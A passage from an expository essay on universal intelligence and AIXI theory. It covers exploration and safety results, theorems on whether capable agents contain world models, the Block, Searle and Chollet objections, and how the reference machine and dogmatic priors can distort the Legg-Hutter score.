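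The main step of the proof shows that, to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it carried out a plan only nine times in such a situation, there would be a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. The agent would behave the same way there and miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is less than 1 in 20,000, and that chance tends to zero as the attempts continue.

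A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents: either the event must happen or opportunities for it must stop arising regularly. Thompson sampling and Inq try everything in this way, even in environments that offer the maximum reward for ever.

Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try repeatedly. They conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable. However, the theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. An agent that could safely rule out some of those environments would not have to test them.

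Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It more often asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn more, and otherwise maximises expected reward. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks. Mentee is not asymptotically optimal, since it may never discover a good plan that its mentor would not try. It is also only as safe as the mentor's choices.

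### Information for its own sake

Orseau also designed agents that seek information instead of reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes three of these knowledge-seeking agents, all of which plan ahead as AIXI does. One values an observation by how much it changes the agent's probabilities over environments. The other two value observations to which they had assigned low probability. These goals are much the same unless the environment involves chance. An agent that values improbable observations can go on watching coin tosses for ever, even after it has learned that the coin is fair and more tosses will teach it nothing.

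In the stay/jump pair, the agent that values changes in its probabilities jumps immediately, because jumping gives it 0.97 bits of information on average and staying gives it none. After jumping, it is certain which environment it is in. Jumping also carries a 60 per cent chance that it will never earn any reward, but this agent doesn't value reward.

An agent that seeks only knowledge scores low even where exploration is safe. In the pair of environments where either left or right is always rewarded, this agent learns which one it is in from its first action. After that, no action gives it new information, so it has no reason to choose the rewarded one. If it chooses at random, it averages 1/2, the same as an agent that ignores its history. The agent that switches after a failure learns the same fact but averages 3/4.

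Learning therefore raises an agent's Υ only to the extent that it increases expected reward, and an agent can lower its score by learning more. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one lever gives slightly less than the maximum reward, one of n others gives the maximum, and the rest give nothing. Suppose n is 100, the maximum is 1, and the first lever gives 0.99. Over 100 cycles, an agent that always pulls the first lever loses a total of 1 compared with the best lever, while Thompson sampling loses about 50 in its search.

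The score also depends on when the agent learns. In the stay/jump pair, an agent that stays for 20 cycles and then jumps eventually finds out which environment it is in. Its average score is less than one ten-millionth below that of the agent that never finds out, because little reward is left by cycle 21. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling can likewise score arbitrarily close to AIXI, given a prior that makes it act like AIXI most of the time. Two agents can therefore have almost identical scores even though one keeps testing its beliefs for ever and the other stops.

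## Whether success shows a model of the environment or stored answers

The Legg-Hutter measure scores what an agent does, not how it does it. An agent that earns a lot of reward may have found out how its environment works, or a designer may have given it the right actions beforehand. When Legg and Hutter write that a successful agent must learn the structure of its environment, they could be making any of these claims:

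- The agent's behaviour fits the structure, so that it does what pays.
- The agent contains an environment model, which is information from which somebody could predict the consequences of its actions.
- The agent acquired that model from its own experience.

On the playground slide, an agent that always chooses "climb" earns the maximum reward. But the instruction "climb" contains no information about how much reward sliding gives, and a designer may have supplied the instruction. High reward is direct evidence only that the agent's behaviour fits its environment. Claims that the agent has a model of the environment, or that it learned what to do, need further arguments.

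### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper whose title became a slogan, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat keeps temperature steady. In the theorem, the regulator receives the system's state and responds with an action, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as it varies more.

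Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action. They call this rule a model because it links each state of the system to a state of the regulator. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that the rule is deterministic, which it would be even if it assigned the same action to every state. For example, a shutter that always stays closed regulates the light in a room perfectly, keeping it equally dark at noon and at midnight, but nobody could use the shutter's rule to predict a sunset.

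Representation theorems in decision theory have a similar limit. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices obey certain consistency rules behaves as if it had beliefs about the world and maximised some expected benefit, but these beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues note that one can even assign a model of the world to an agent that acts purely at random.

### Causal models and changed environments

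*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. The agent makes a decision whose reward depends on other variables, and it must keep doing well when somebody changes how those variables behave.

Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella. As long as low readings go with rain, the agent doesn't need to know what causes what. But it should stop relying on the barometer if somebody tampers with it, and carry the umbrella more often if the climate becomes wetter. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough variety of such changes must contain an approximate causal model of which variables influence which others and how strongly. If the agent adapts perfectly, the model is exact. They assume that no single decision is best after every change, which rules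 out cases like the closed shutter. The model covers only variables that influence the reward, so this result has the same restriction as Legg and Hutter's claim.

### How to extract a model from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to its senses without any internal description of the world. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues limits this idea. It applies to an agent that can follow many different instructions in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always observes the current one, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.

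An instruction, or goal, is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal offers two sequences of three sub-goals each, so its depth is 3. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ at 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time where the best agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't act at random, but it assumes nothing about the agent's inner workings or training.

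To find the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, one offers the agent a series of bets. The agent must try a in s ten times. It can bet that at most k of these attempts will lead to s′, or that more than k will. It has to open with one action to make the first bet and with another to make the second, so its opening move reveals its choice. If p is 0.3, the bets have these chances:

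| k | At most k of 10 | More than k of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent switches to "at most k" when k reaches 3. The procedure subtracts a half from 3 and divides by the number of attempts, 10, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The estimate is less precise for a less reliable agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. Its switch could come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.15 to 0.35. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment.

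Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 1/2, the error for a perfect agent is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. The 0.07 limit also holds at depth 1,001 for an agent whose success rate is only a tenth of the best possible. Even an agent that usually fails at long goals must therefore have accurate information. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because if p is 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be as high as 0.0045, more than four times p.

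Short-sighted agents are fully exempt. An agent that must achieve every goal in the very next step needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Suppose all actions lead to s′ with the same probability. Every choice is then optimal, whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99, so the probability cannot be inferred from the agent's choice. Similarly, in the Two Coins Game, guessing 1 is best for any coins whose chance of heads is between one third and two thirds, so a player can make the best guess without knowing the chance more precisely.

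Even a far-sighted agent may lack causal knowledge. If two parts of the environment change at the same moment, the probabilities the procedure recovers don't show which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

### The experiment and later extensions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least training, at the smallest depth setting of 10. For those with the most training, it was 0.066 at a setting of 10, 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 from 200 upwards. The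 procedure still worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not cover them.

The error probably stopped falling because the agents' own models had errors of about the same size. In 10,000 steps an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Its estimate of a probability of 1/5 will then be off by about 0.03 on average, which matches the error of the extracted model. Each agent had built an explicit model from its data and used it to choose its actions, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model from behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model ends up with one.

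*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for each bet is always at least half as successful as the best agent, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

Cifuentes also found simpler questions that reveal more. The agent chooses between reaching s′ several times in a row and missing it several times in a row, instead of betting on totals. If p is 0.2, a perfect agent chooses one hit over eight straight misses, which have a 17 per cent chance, but chooses seven straight misses, which have a 21 per cent chance, over one hit. These two choices alone show that p is between about 0.188 and 0.204.

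The theorem holds even when the agent cannot see the state of its environment. After its opening move, the agent can act at random and still succeed as often as any other, because it has unlimited time and will eventually try a in s often enough. It needs to know p only to choose the better bet, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if delay reduced the chance of success. Both conditions matter for the Legg-Hutter measure, because its agents see only observations and rewards, and many of its environments give less reward for later success.

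### Enough stored answers amount to a model

Suppose a designer gave the agent a table of the best opening move for every bet in the procedure. The agent would pass the test, and anybody could extract the probabilities from its moves. The theorem therefore shows that stored answers to enough questions contain the same information as a model, and it doesn't distinguish between the two.

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or knows anything in a deeper sense. They also say that the agent must have "learned" the model, but the proof doesn't show this because it concerns only the finished policy. A designer who knew the probabilities could have built the model in.

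Researchers can look for more direct evidence inside the agent. Some train a second program to read features of the environment, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from a neural network's activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as if the pieces had moved. This can show that the network uses the information, but the result applies only to that network. It can also be unclear whether the information was in the network or came from the second program.

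The theorem also applies less directly to universal intelligence than its title suggests. It assumes an agent that receives instructions and can recover from any mistake, whereas an agent in a Legg-Hutter environment has to infer what earns reward and may face irreversible choices. In the stay/jump pair, AIXI never learns what jumping does, yet it has the highest possible score, so a high score cannot imply a complete model of every environment.

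### Models that keep only what matters for reward

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent can ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) makes this idea precise. An agent can evaluate an action by adding the expected immediate reward to the expected score of the next state, where the score estimates later reward. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if this calculation gives the same results with either model for chosen sets of policies and ways to score states.

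Suppose an action leads half the time to state A, which scores 1, and half the time to state B, which scores 0. In a false model, the action always leads to state C, which scores 0.5. If the immediate rewards agree, the action has the same value under the false model as in reality, and an agent loses nothing by using that model. But if a new goal gives A a score of 1 and all other states 0, the action is worth 0.5 in reality and 0 under the false model.

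Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and ways of scoring, until only the true model remains. This agrees with the 2025 theorem, where the agent must pursue goals that mention every state and every transition. An agent with only one goal can manage with a much less complete model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Each Legg-Hutter environment has one fixed rule for reward, so even a perfect score in it requires at most a value-equivalent model.

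### An agent that predicts itself

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues described in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments, as AIXI does, but adds a mixture of possible policies for itself. The weight of each policy depends on how well it has predicted the agent's own actions (*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, 2025). AIXI plans by searching through all the actions it could take later. Self-AIXI instead estimates the reward that would follow each current action if it then behaved as it expects to, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

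Self-AIXI contains an explicit environment model, so it doesn't conflict with the 2025 theorem. It omits only the search. Its estimates still include later rewards, so it doesn't show that an agent can succeed without considering them.

Without the search, an agent can do badly even if it knows exactly how its environment works. On a taller slide with a two-step ladder, an agent halfway up can either climb on or step back down. Suppose Self-AIXI knows exactly how this slide works but expects that it would step back down from halfway. A first step up then seems useless, so it rests at the bottom and earns a small reward. Because it never gets halfway up, it never discovers that it would climb on from there. Occasional random moves would solve this by sometimes taking it halfway up. There it would choose to climb on because the large reward was close, and it would learn to expect this of itself.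 The first step would then seem worthwhile too.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but only under strong assumptions. One is that its mixture of policies includes its own policy, and they didn't construct one that does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI fails to converge to AIXI for some computable environment and some reference machine, even if it searches any fixed number of steps ahead before relying on its prediction of itself. Kim and Lee therefore add random exploration and prove that this version eventually comes close to the best possible performance, with a gap that depends on how often it explores. They still assume that the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses.

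### An agent without an explicit environment model

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no explicit environment model and never predicts the next observation or simulates what might happen. It predicts how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. Its hypotheses are rules for predicting future reward, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does with environments.

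If AIQI predicts the total of its next 66 rewards, it has to wait 66 cycles to learn whether it was right. It therefore divides its predictions into series and adds a result to each series only at intervals longer than this wait. Suppose AIQI has to come within 0.1 of the best possible value, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per cycle. Under Kim and Lee's conditions, it could predict the total of the next 66 rewards in steps of a thousandth, use intervals of 104 cycles, and act at random once in every thousand cycles.

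Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes this close both in the true environment and in the mixture of environments that AIXI uses. AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct rule for predicting reward, but that rule depends on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictions. Theorists can satisfy this requirement with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. No ordinary computer can fully implement one.

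Kim and Lee conclude that near-optimal behaviour doesn't require an explicit environment model, whereas Richens and colleagues use the heading "No model-free path to general agents". Both can be right, because Kim and Lee describe how the agent works, while Richens and colleagues describe what somebody could infer from its choices. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues also doesn't apply directly to AIQI, because AIQI pursues only one kind of reward in its environment.

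The theorem of Richens and colleagues might apply if the environment kept displaying new instructions and rewarded the agent for carrying them out. If AIQI became good enough at all of them, we could extract a model of the environment from its choices, even though nobody had built one in. But AIQI's guarantee may be too weak for this. It ensures only that AIQI comes within a fixed distance of the best value, so AIQI can ignore goals whose best chance of success is very small, whereas the theorem requires the agent to achieve a fixed fraction of the best chance for every goal.

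AIQI plans in the broad sense that Legg and Hutter's claim requires. It chooses each action for the later rewards it expects to follow, though it never works out a sequence of future actions.

### Block's look-up table and Searle's room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation using only a huge table. The table lists a suitable reply for every conversation that could have taken place so far. Block thought it was obvious that such a machine would not be intelligent, whatever tests it passed.

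His objection applies to universal intelligence too, because a finite table can score almost as highly as AIXI. Every environment gives a total reward of at most 1, so after enough cycles very little expected reward remains. A table could list what the version of AIXI that maximises the measure would do after every possible history up to that point. An agent that followed this table and then repeated one action forever would lose almost no expected reward. The formula would therefore score it close to the maximum, even though nobody could ever build the table. With only two possible observations and two possible rewards, a table for 100 cycles would need about 10⁶⁰ entries.

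Legg and Hutter accept this, and reply that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. A high score therefore cannot show where an agent's abilities came from.

The table does learn in the minimal sense that the argument from reward to learning requires. In the left/right pair, for example, its entry after a failed "left" is "right". But whoever filled in the table had already worked out how to respond to each history. The score therefore supports the claim that successful agents adapt, but not the claim that they acquired that ability.

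In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that the man still does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules would not either.

Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. If it does, their measure already counts it, because the measure covers performance in every well-defined situation. If it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care, and they aren't sure how one would define it. This reply restricts the word "intelligence" to performance, which Searle's argument doesn't concern. He would agree that the room performs well, so the reply doesn't refute him.

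The reply works only for the complete measure, since an agent can pass any limited test with prepared answers.

### Skill that designers can buy

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can produce it by building in knowledge of a task or by supplying enough training data to cover nearly everything that might come up. OpenAI Five, for example, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on about 45,000 years' worth of games. Legg and Hutter note that people once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, but that a machine's performance on these tasks is now almost no evidence of its intelligence.

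Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from them. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet designed the ARC tests on this principle. His formula also relies on program length to measure knowledge and difficulty, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

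Universal intelligence already takes some account of efficiency, because an agent loses reward while it learns. How much it loses depends on how the environment spreads out its payments. Take the left/right pair, with agents that start with left and switch after a certain number of failures. In one version the payments halve each round, and in another the payment in round k is 1/(k(k+1)). A third version begins with ten unpaid practice rounds that show whether each choice was right, and its payments then halve each round. The average totals are:

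| Failures before switching | Payments halve | Payments of 1/(k(k+1)) | Ten practice rounds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| Never switches | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Fast learners gain most when much of the reward comes early, and nothing when agents can practise without losing reward. An overall score combines these cases, so it generally favours fast learners but doesn't measure their speed separately.

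The measure doesn't lower an agent's score for knowledge it had before the first cycle. If one agent discovers a rule by trial and error and another has the same rule built in, the second scores higher because it makes fewer mistakes. Chollet's definition would subtract this advantage. Built-in answers for one complex task add very little to the score, as with Deep Blue, but general knowledge that helps in many simple environments can raise it a great deal. AIXI starts with the universal prior, so it has the exact weight of each environment from the start.

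Chollet's definition is more useful for judging a method of learning, or for predicting how a system will handle a task its designers didn't prepare it for, while Legg and Hutter's is more useful for describing what a finished agent can achieve, wherever its abilities came from.

### Whether limited resources belong in the definition

Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that limited resources belong in the definition of intelligence. An intelligent system in his sense has a fixed processing capacity, must respond in real time, and must accept tasks its designers didn't foresee. On this view, a machine with unlimited time would not need intelligence, because it could try everything. AIXI, which considers every program and every possible future, would therefore be a poor example of intelligence.

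Legg and Hutter replied in 2007 that a resource limit in a definition of intelligence is either unnecessary or wrong. If the physical world limits every machine, the definition doesn't need to repeat this. If a breakthrough in computation removed the limit, the definition would be wrong, which is also their objection to Smith's polynomial-time limit. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as a separate but important matter, and describe a central aim of AI as getting the most intelligence from a given amount of computation.

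The rat example is persuasive because we usually judge people and animals by what they can do. The claim that a limit would be superfluous is weaker. Physical limits determine which programs are useful, but they don't change the score, because in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment waits for each action.

Scoring a program together with the computer that runs it would account for these limits without changing the formula. Suppose the computer must send an action within one second, and sends a fixed default action if the program hasn't finished. This combination is also an agent, with its own universal intelligence. A slow program would score about the same as an agent that ignores its history, while a faster, less thorough one might score much higher. The ranking would then depend on the computer and the deadline, a dependence Legg and Hutter wanted to keep out of their definition.

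## How the reference machine and the weighting shape the score

The formula weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on which machine runs the program. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change program lengths, but it constrains the scores much less.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Take two universal machines, U and W. Because W is universal, some program q makes it imitate U. If p is the shortest program for x on U, then q followed by p produces x on W. So the complexity of x on W is at most its complexity on U plus the length of q. The same argument works in the other direction with another translator. For every x, therefore,

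|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c

where c is the length of the longer translator and doesn't depend on x. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines.

If an object has a complexity of a million bits, a difference of 50 bits hardly matters. But K appears in the formula as an exponent, so 50 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A few bits are enough to reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with three environments, the complexities were 2, 4 and 10 bits, and the learner beat the specialist by 0.225 to 0.032. Suppose that on another machine the same environments have complexities of 10, 12 and 2 bits:

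| New K | Weight | Specialist's value | Adds to score | Learner's value | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.00010 | 0.75 | 0.00073 |
| 12 | 1/4,096 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.6 | 0.00015 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.25000 | 0.2 | 0.05000 |
| Total | | | 0.25012 | | 0.05088 |

The specialist now scores almost five times as much as the learner, though neither agent behaves differently and no environment's complexity has changed by more than 8 bits.

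The theorem guarantees that two agents keep their order only if one leads by a large enough factor. If c is 8, changing the machine can change each score by a factor of at most 2⁸, so the ratio of two scores can change by a factor of at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536. An agent that scores more than 65,536 times as high as another on one machine therefore stays ahead on the other. But such a lead may be impossible. Suppose an environment that gives every agent the maximum total reward has a 10-bit program. Every agent then scores at least 1/1,024, and since no score exceeds 1, no agent can lead another by a factor of more than 1,024.

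The choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction. Leike and Hutter note that when Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, it makes at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity in errors, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. They know of no such theorem for AIXI, whose prior also affects which actions it ever tries.

Hibbard showed that somebody could rig the measure by choosing a reference machine that makes the score depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment μ and any small number ε, there is a machine on which every agent's score lies between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε. On this machine the one-bit program "1" produces μ. Running anything else requires n + 1 zeros in front of the program for the original machine, which cuts its weight by a factor of 2ⁿ⁺¹. If μ is chess and n is 20, all other environments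 together add less than a millionth to any agent's score, so Deep Blue would have one of the highest scores possible.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly. They use their discounted version of the measure, in which values run from 0 to 1. They allow any weighting that gives every environment some weight, adds up to at most 1, and can be approximated from below by a program. This lets them shrink all the weights in an ordinary universal prior and give most of the total to any single environment they choose.

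Leike and Hutter build what they call a dogmatic prior around any computable policy π, such as "always pull the first lever". They design an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

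They prove that the action π would take is the only optimal one under the new prior whenever the agent has followed π so far and π's expected value in the ordinary mixture is above ε.

If ε is 0.01, AIXI gives the threatening environment a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. Following π doesn't change this probability, because both parts of the prior predict the same observations and rewards until the agent disobeys. Disobeying is worth at most 0.0099, since it can earn something only in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. If the first lever pays 0.1 on average, AIXI keeps pulling it, even if a second lever would pay 0.9. Under an ordinary prior AIXI may stop exploring after some disappointing attempts, but under this one it never tries the second lever.

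The policy π can do worse than random guessing. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI copies it and averages a reward of 1/3 per cycle, while random guessing would average 1/2. AIXI departs from π only if π's expected future reward falls to about ε or below, or if AIXI ignores future rewards. An agent that values only the next reward can succeed at sequence prediction under any of these priors, because the threat of later losses doesn't affect its choices.

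Leike and Hutter derive three results about Υ. Each holds for every ε above 0, however small:

- For any weighting, there is a second weighting such that AIXI built with the second scores less than ε above the lowest possible score under the first.
- For any AIXI, there is a weighting under which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a weighting under which it scores within ε of the maximum.

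The first and third results use the dogmatic prior. The second needs only an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If that environment has a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores almost as low as possible. The third result means that an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent can.

An agent that uses AIXI's methods to minimise reward gets the lowest possible score. That score is above 0 because some environments reward every agent, and the highest possible score is below 1 because some environments reward none. Some scores between these limits may be unattainable. If one environment has a weight of 0.999, and the agent's first action there determines whether it gets full reward or none, every agent that doesn't choose that action at random scores above 0.999 or below 0.001.

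### Why no ranking holds on every machine

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Unlike Υ, this property doesn't use weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of machine. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments.

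Suppose some policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then there is a first history after which the two act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward for ever to an agent that acts as π does, and nothing to any other. In that environment π beats σ, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment", and every policy has such environments.

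Combined with Hibbard's construction, the proof shows that no ranking of two deterministic agents holds on all universal machines if the agents act differently after some history that both can reach while there is still reward to win. Each agent has a buddy environment in which it does better than the other. The first agent scores higher on a machine that gives nearly all the weight to its buddy environment, and the second scores higher on a machine that favours its own. One can therefore defend a ranking of two such agents only by ruling out some machines.

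### How little complex tasks count

Even with an unobjectionable machine, the weights heavily favour simple environments. Alexander objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Hibbard makes the similar point that, on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. An agent that makes a few lucky choices early in very simple environments can therefore gain a lead that a better agent cannot make up by acting well in difficult ones.

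Alexander doesn't derive the figure of 100, and it cannot hold for every machine, since on some machines no program is that short. Complex environments can also matter as a group. Suppose the Two Coins Game comes with a fixed display of 200 arbitrary zeros and ones, and describing the display takes 10 bits plus the digits themselves. Each version then has about 10⁻⁶³ of the plain game's weight, but there are 2²⁰⁰ versions, so together they have about a thousandth of the plain game's weight. An agent that has learned to play the coin game and ignore the display gets credit in all of them. Skill at a task whose own rules take many bits to describe, such as chess or tax law, barely counts.

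Hibbard questions why the measure should favour simplicity. By Occam's razor, an agent working out what kind of environment it is in should prefer short programs as answers. In the measure, however, the programs are the questions, and longer ones are harder, so they arguably deserve more marks. Hibbard concedes that one may want to weight environments by their probability. This is a good defence of Legg and Hutter's weighting if the score is an expected reward in an unknown environment, but a weaker one if the score is meant to work like an examination mark.

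A measure limited to a finite number of environments can give complex ones more weight. Hibbard's version for finite state machines sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of states, and within those limits the weights may rise with complexity, but the upper limit is another arbitrary choice.

### The no-free-lunch objection

Bruce Edmonds argued in 2006 that the No Free Lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied in 2007 that their measure weights environments unequally.

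Hibbard considers environments that are finite state machines and never return to an earlier state. He shows that if all machines with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent scores exactly the average of the possible rewards. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1, and an action in state 7 gives a reward of 0. Another environment in the class is identical except that this action gives a reward of 1. The agent can be in state 7 only once, so it cannot tell from anything it saw earlier which of the two environments it is in. The same holds for every state and action, so every agent averages 1/2.

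Hibbard thinks the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People still learn, by treating a new situation like similar ones they have met. He concludes that weights based on program length favour environments that agents can learn from, but only if the reference machine is well chosen.

The last condition matters because unequal weights don't guarantee that learning raises an agent's score. Hibbard thought it would be interesting to find a universal machine on which all agents score almost the same. Leike and Hutter later built one for agents that care only about their first m cycles, using a version of the measure that adds up the weights of programs. Every program on their machine begins with m extra bits, one for each of those cycles. If the agent has two actions, each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the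 other one in that cycle. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so on average the agent's choices have no effect on its rewards, and every policy is optimal. The 2007 reply therefore works only for machines that don't swap actions like this.

Legg and Hutter allowed that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though they knew of none. In Leike and Hutter's discounted version, no such limit can be lower than AIXI's score, because a large enough table of stored actions can score arbitrarily close to it. There may still be a lower limit for machines that could be built.

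Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) recently revived the objection as an argument against generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they classify Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible". They cite the No Free Lunch theorem and argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They would rather aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and that can also fill gaps in human skill.

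The first part of this argument, about energy, fails for the same reason as Edmonds's. It assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but one procedure can often serve many tasks. In the left/right pair, an agent that switches after a failure handles both environments with a single rule. The measure also does not require strong performance everywhere. It gives every agent a number, and an agent can score well while failing at nearly all complex tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources at the specialist's own task. This is compatible with the measure, but it is a reason to ask whether the weights reflect the tasks that people care about.

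The same paper describes a dispute about whether human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that its argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and said that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is outstanding at chess compared with other people but weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Both sides can be right, because only Hassabis and Musk assume unlimited resources.

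### Limiting the machine

If some machines have to be ruled out, the obvious candidates are complicated ones. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's state-symbol complexity, which depends on how many internal states and tape symbols it uses. They expect, but don't prove, that switching from one simple machine to another will make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also say, again without proof, that the order of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

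A limit of this kind would exclude a machine with the rules of chess built in. It might not exclude dogmatic machines, because a policy such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

Leike and Hutter consider a related test, which accepts a machine only if short translators connect it with a standard machine in both directions. The machine that scrambles actions fails this test when m is large, because it needs m extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, but the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the translator's length depends mainly on the standard machine and the policy's complexity. The test would therefore have to be very strict to exclude simple dogmas. Somebody would also have to choose the standard machine, which brings back the original problem.

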